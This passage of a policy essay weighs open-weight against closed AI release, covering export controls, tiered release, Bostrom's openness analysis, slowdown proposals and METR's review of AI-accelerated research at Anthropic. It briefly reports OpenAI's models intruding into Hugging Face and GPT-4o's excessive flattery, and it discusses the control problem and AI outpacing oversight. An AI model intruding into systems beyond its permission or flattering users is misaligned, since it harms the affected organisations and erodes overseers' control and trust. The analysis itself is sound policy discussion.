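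DIGIT reported that security executives from the US and allied countries signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. After two weeks, about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026)). Anthropic's security programme had members in more than 15 countries by then, so foreign defenders apparently waited longest.

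It isn't clear how much harm the order did. Nobody has published a count of the repairs it delayed, and defenders still had Anthropic's older models. But attackers who used something else lost nothing, so for nearly three weeks the order hindered defenders more than attackers, as advocates of openness would predict. The case also supports their point about independence, since no government can switch off a model that a hospital has already downloaded.

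Reddie explains that open-weight models have also so far not been subject to export licensing rules, because nobody can contain them after publication. Oddly, the government can therefore write to a company that hosts a model and monitors its users, but has no comparable power over a model that nobody monitors. If that continues, a developer might publish its model's weights to avoid the controls.

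The government's role in choosing who gets closed models has since grown. In July, two people told CNBC that the White House had begun deciding which organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

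### If only one country stops

A national ban on releasing weights reduces what attackers can download only if that country's developers publish the best open models, and American developers currently don't. An attacker in December 2026 could have downloaded Moonshot's K3.1 Pro even if American developers had published nothing. If Chinese developers had published nothing, the attacker might have had to use something like Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months further behind by Raschka's estimates. On these rough figures, an American ban would have gained defenders no time and left American users more dependent on Chinese models.

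Chinese policy therefore matters more than American policy for how capable open models become, at least for now. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about how fast AI was advancing. The Wire China (2026) argued that openness had so far suited both Beijing and China's AI industry, but that limits might now be necessary.

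China has reasons to limit open release. A model that can attack American networks can attack Chinese ones, and if Chinese developers take the lead, Beijing may not want to give their best work to rivals. But releasing weights for free has won Chinese companies customers all over the world. A Chinese standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and list prohibited uses, which are much weaker measures than a ban. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November, so any limits in force then did not apply to every model.

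Restraint can also spread without a law, as Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data suggest. Neither step would stop a less careful developer, but only a few companies can afford to train models near the frontier, so agreement among them would cover much of the risk from those models.

### Release in tiers

A developer can match how openly it releases a model to what the model can do. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that most models stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, only researchers who apply and are approved could download it, as with medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could run experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't access the weights. Under the proposal, government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds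 and tests.

With approved downloads, one leak makes the model public for good. Suppose 200 laboratories receive the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks them that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but researchers then depend on whoever runs it, and many of them want open weights to escape that dependence.

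The most detailed scheme for deciding between tiers is the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first three factors add to the risk, and the fourth determines how much risk is acceptable. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable once defences have improved.

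Developers have to judge an open model by what a well-funded team could make it do after removing its safeguards, so it reaches each threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed model would. The team doesn't even have to be the eventual attacker. It can publish the stripped version for people who couldn't have made it themselves. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
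|---|---|
| Green: acceptable even after hostile modification | Publishes the weights, with documentation |
| Yellow: tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, limits downloads to approved users, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
| Red: unacceptable | Suspends the release |

The release of GLM-5.3 shows how the yellow zone might work. Z.ai first let approved security partners test the model in controlled settings, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights last. If a model's weights are already public when it turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework can only recommend that hosting platforms and others try to limit the damage.

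The framework clearly improves on current practice, since most open-weight developers in RAND's review met none of its evaluation criteria. But it sets no numerical thresholds for combining the four factors, and it leaves the decision with the developer, which may be under pressure to release before a competitor does. It also applies the heaviest scrutiny only to open models that exceed the closed frontier, and less to those that match it. That could be too lenient. Attackers can't freely use a closed model that its developer reserves for approved defenders, so an open model of equal ability could greatly increase what they can do.

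## Is faster progress itself good for safety?

The framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026 allows for a model that is too dangerous to release now but acceptable once defences have improved. Improving defences takes time, and faster progress in AI leaves less of it. The advocates' claims that openness speeds up progress and that it improves safety can therefore conflict. If openness speeds up the growth of AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety work, it may make the world more dangerous.

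### When both claims hold

An example with invented numbers shows the condition. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months, and safety researchers need to finish 100 projects before then. They finish four a month, so they will end up four short. Now suppose openness makes AI's abilities improve 20% faster, which brings the dangerous level forward to month 20. The result depends on how much openness also helps the safety researchers:

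| Effect of openness | Months until the dangerous level | Safety projects finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| Abilities 20% faster, safety work 10% faster | 20 | 88 |
| Both 20% faster | 20 | 96 |
| Abilities 20% faster, safety work 50% faster | 20 | 120 |

Openness can speed up progress and also improve safety if it speeds up safety work by a larger factor than work on abilities. In this example, safety work has to go at least 25% faster for the researchers to finish in time.

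Some preparations, such as passing laws, replacing old cryptography and manufacturing vaccines, are slow and don't speed up when researchers become more productive. A law that takes 22 months to pass and enforce would be ready in time without openness but two months late with it.

The example also treats the two kinds of work as separate, but better AI helps safety researchers too. One commenter, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months might decide the outcome. If he is right, an extra month is worth far more late in AI development than early, and whoever is in the lead at that point needs to be able to slow down.

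### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect that ability. By openness he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and ideas as promptly as possible, so his argument is about open research and shared platforms and covers downloadable weights only by extension.

He expected openness to spread existing techniques in the short run, with a positive effect that would be small because so much was already public. Over a longer period, a company that chose to be open would plausibly speed up progress, while a rule that forced openness on everyone might slow it by making research less profitable.

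For the long run, Bostrom considered the control problem, which is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the problem of getting whoever controls it to use it for the common good. Faster progress would leave less time to solve the control problem. It would also bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters a lot to people alive today, since almost 1% of them die each year. Advanced AI might also prevent other catastrophes. Bostrom thought all these effects were fairly weak, because a bit more openness would change the pace of progress only modestly.

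He was much more worried that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Suppose making a finished AI system safe takes another six months. A developer could do that work and still be first with a year's lead, but not with a month's. A leader with close rivals may also fall behind if it adopts a safety measure that makes its system slower.

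More competitors also make it harder for everyone to agree to wait. If each independently has a 90% chance of waiting, three competitors will all wait 73% of the time, but 20 will all wait only 12% of the time.

Bostrom offered arguments on both sides about whether openness would help safety work more than it would help work on abilities. Safety researchers probably publish more already, so extra openness would help them less. But a developer gets less objective feedback about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders can correct that bias. They may also care more about the public good than employees do, though the reverse could be true if the developer is unusually conscientious.

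He ended up favouring partial openness, in which developers would share their safety techniques and let outsiders examine their plans and goals, but not necessarily publish their code.

### What has happened since 2017

The leading companies now publish far less about their methods, and the race is close anyway. It might have been even closer with more openness, so this doesn't refute Bostrom. But secrecy isn't enough to give a leader room to slow down, because rivals can hire each other's staff, distil each other's models and spend more on chips.

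His prediction about pausing has held up fairly well. In July 2026 hundreds of employees of frontier companies signed a statement saying that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A partial counterexample came the same month, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the intrusion at Hugging Face by his company's models had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a leading company can stop when something alarms it, but stopping to deal with a security breach is much easier than spending six months on the safety of a finished model while rivals catch up.

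Bostrom also suggested that a developer might start open and close later, when the risks were higher. It would get the early benefits, and most of what it had published would have spread by then. OpenAI followed roughly this path from GPT-1 to GPT-4, whatever its reasons. But Bostrom had already pointed out that if a developer can reverse its openness, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Meta's users learned this when the company closed Muse Spark.

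### The case for spreading AI widely

People who want AI to be widely available fear that a few companies or governments will otherwise control it. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described this fear as justified and noted that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. LeCun goes further in a statement quoted by CSET, calling the dangers of proprietary AI systems "considerably higher" than those of any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones.

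Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but he doubted that having many AI systems would keep each of them under control. Openness encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems may all share the same flaw. He also worried about technologies that make attack easier than defence, because the more people who can use such a technology, the more likely it is that someone will attack with it.

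Openness may also redistribute power less than its advocates hope. At the United Nations open-source event in June 2026, Under-Secretary-General Amandeep Gill said that openness counters concentration, but that access to a model isn't the same as the ability to build with it. Countries also need skills and computing power. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gains independence from American suppliers but still depends on Moonshot for the next version unless it can train its own.

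Wide use should also help society adapt. Teachers, banks and police forces get used to each new ability while it is still weak, and people discover faults before the faults can do much damage. This is a strong argument against developing powerful AI in secret and releasing it all at once, but a weaker one for downloadable weights, because a hosted service that millions of people use also exposes faults. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's excessive flattery that way. Some faults may also appear only in very capable systems, in which case experience with weak ones would make people overconfident.

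To plan ahead, people mainly need to know what the best models can do and what their developers expect next. A company can publish that without releasing weights or code. Bostrom thought such disclosures would help governments and the public prepare, though they might also spur rivals on.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, four days after the open letter defending open weights. Its signatories warn that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They want the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast the frontier advances, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,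 describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary.

The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison. Signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's Pachocki. An early count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees therefore didn't sign, but senior researchers were heavily represented, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

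Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. He objected that "strengthen oversight" and "develop security measures", two of the reasons given for buying time, would be no use against AI that was improving itself.

Openness could help or hinder such a slowdown, depending on what developers share:

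- **Plans and training runs.** Each country would need to check that the others were complying. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wants companies to start by disclosing more about how they train models, use them internally and measure the pace of progress. The charts of pretraining loss that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November are a small step in this direction.
- **Safety techniques.** Sharing these makes better use of any time gained, and Bostrom considered it clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else.
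- **Methods that make training cheaper.** If governments set the pace by limiting computation, better methods erode the limit. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could after two years get the same result with a thirty-sixth of the computation.
- **Weights.** People who had downloaded a model could go on using it for AI research where no inspector would see them, though they would need a lot of chips to get far. Open-weight developers would also catch up with the frontier during a slowdown unless they took part.

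Because of the last problem, any agreement would need to include the developers of open models. In its endorsement, OpenAI mentions working with the open-source community, and Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nearly all the developers of the strongest models, open and closed, are in those two countries. An agreement between American companies alone would leave out the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba.

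### Does a lasting closed lead make open models safe?

The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about open weights than many people who fear advanced AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones and probably will continue to. If closed companies learn to make their AI safe and open models turn out to be dangerous, he argues, those companies will have six months to warn people and prepare defences. He thinks defenders will still have the advantage after that.

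He had opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, he imagined advanced AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone with a copy become a frontier developer. Training now takes so much computing power that, he says, people can use an open model but not improve on it. That is a bit too strong, since the maker of Cursor built its own coding model on a version of Kimi. But very few people who download a model could train its successor, so his main reason for changing his mind looks sound.

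Most estimates for 2026 put closed models four to seven months ahead of open ones, but a slowdown may eliminate that lead. If the closed companies paused for six months and open developers carried on, the open models would catch up. The closed companies can use their lead to make their own models safer or to prepare society for open ones, and a pause would reduce the time they have for both.

Six months also helps defenders far more in software than in biology, where defences take years. If AI progress doubles in speed, those six months will bring as many new abilities as a year does now, but courts and hospitals will adapt no faster.

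Alexander admits that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so his argument depends on closed companies solving that problem first. If they fail, closed models, like those that broke into Hugging Face, will be a more urgent danger than open ones because they are more capable.

He takes misuse by criminals more seriously, but he would not spend political effort on a ban now because he expects politicians to ignore warnings and then react strongly to the first real disaster. Hackers might use open models to cause billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. The US government reacted abruptly in June with its order on Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic could switch that model off. A ban on open weights would not remove copies people had already downloaded, including copies of the model that had caused the disaster.

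Waiting for a warning is riskiest in biology. Alexander notes that the typical bioterrorist attack by a non-state group has killed nobody. He expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would alarm governments before a much deadlier one. But he acknowledges that attacks are so rare that there might be none before AI makes them far deadlier.

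That risk depends on how often people try. Suppose AI takes a year to get from the first level to the second. If serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, there is a 61% chance of no attempt, and so no warning, during that year. If AI also makes attempts more common, as he thinks likely, and the average rises to two a year, the chance of no warning falls to 14%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but even a 14% chance is high when the next attack could start a pandemic.

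### Faster progress inside a closed company

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the best case for examining the harms and possible benefits of secrecy. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and figures on computing, and interviewed about 15 staff, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

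METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the pace had risen 1.9-fold. The company's use of computing power had not grown faster than before, so that wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. People still ran the research and mostly used AI as an assistant.

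According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave little weight to this figure, the most dramatic one. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because its employees work faster at their own tasks. The index has weaknesses too, since it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

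Progress sped up sharply at Anthropic, which keeps its weights and most of its methods secret. Keeping research closed doesn't necessarily give society more time to prepare, and it can hide how little time is left. Much of the evidence for the acceleration came from unreleased models, so people who tested only Anthropic's public models could easily have missed it.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic removed the evidence because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing exactly what drove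 the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

Outsiders lost the chance to judge the evidence for themselves, which matters because METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so other researchers can't check the part that would help most in predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

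Outsiders also can't tell how much the secrecy slowed Anthropic's rivals. Suppose one of the redacted methods would let a rival work one and a half times as fast, and that the rival would have found it four months later anyway. Publishing the method would give that rival the equivalent of two extra months of progress at its old pace, and might do the same for every other developer. If the leading rivals already use the method, redacting it did almost nothing to slow them. The redaction also protects Anthropic's business, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

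By Bostrom's reasoning, a bigger lead at least gives a careful developer more room to slow down. But the lead makes AI safer only if the developer is willing to give some of it up. On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR estimated that Anthropic was still moving at twice its earlier pace in October.

METR's access was a form of the partial openness that Bostrom recommended, and it exposed errors without requiring Anthropic to publish weights or code. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according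 to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Bostrom thought outsiders could correct this kind of bias.

METR depends on companies for that access, although it takes no payment from them for its work. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. If lawmakers kept the report secret, they could compare METR's conclusions with the evidence without revealing the methods to every rival.
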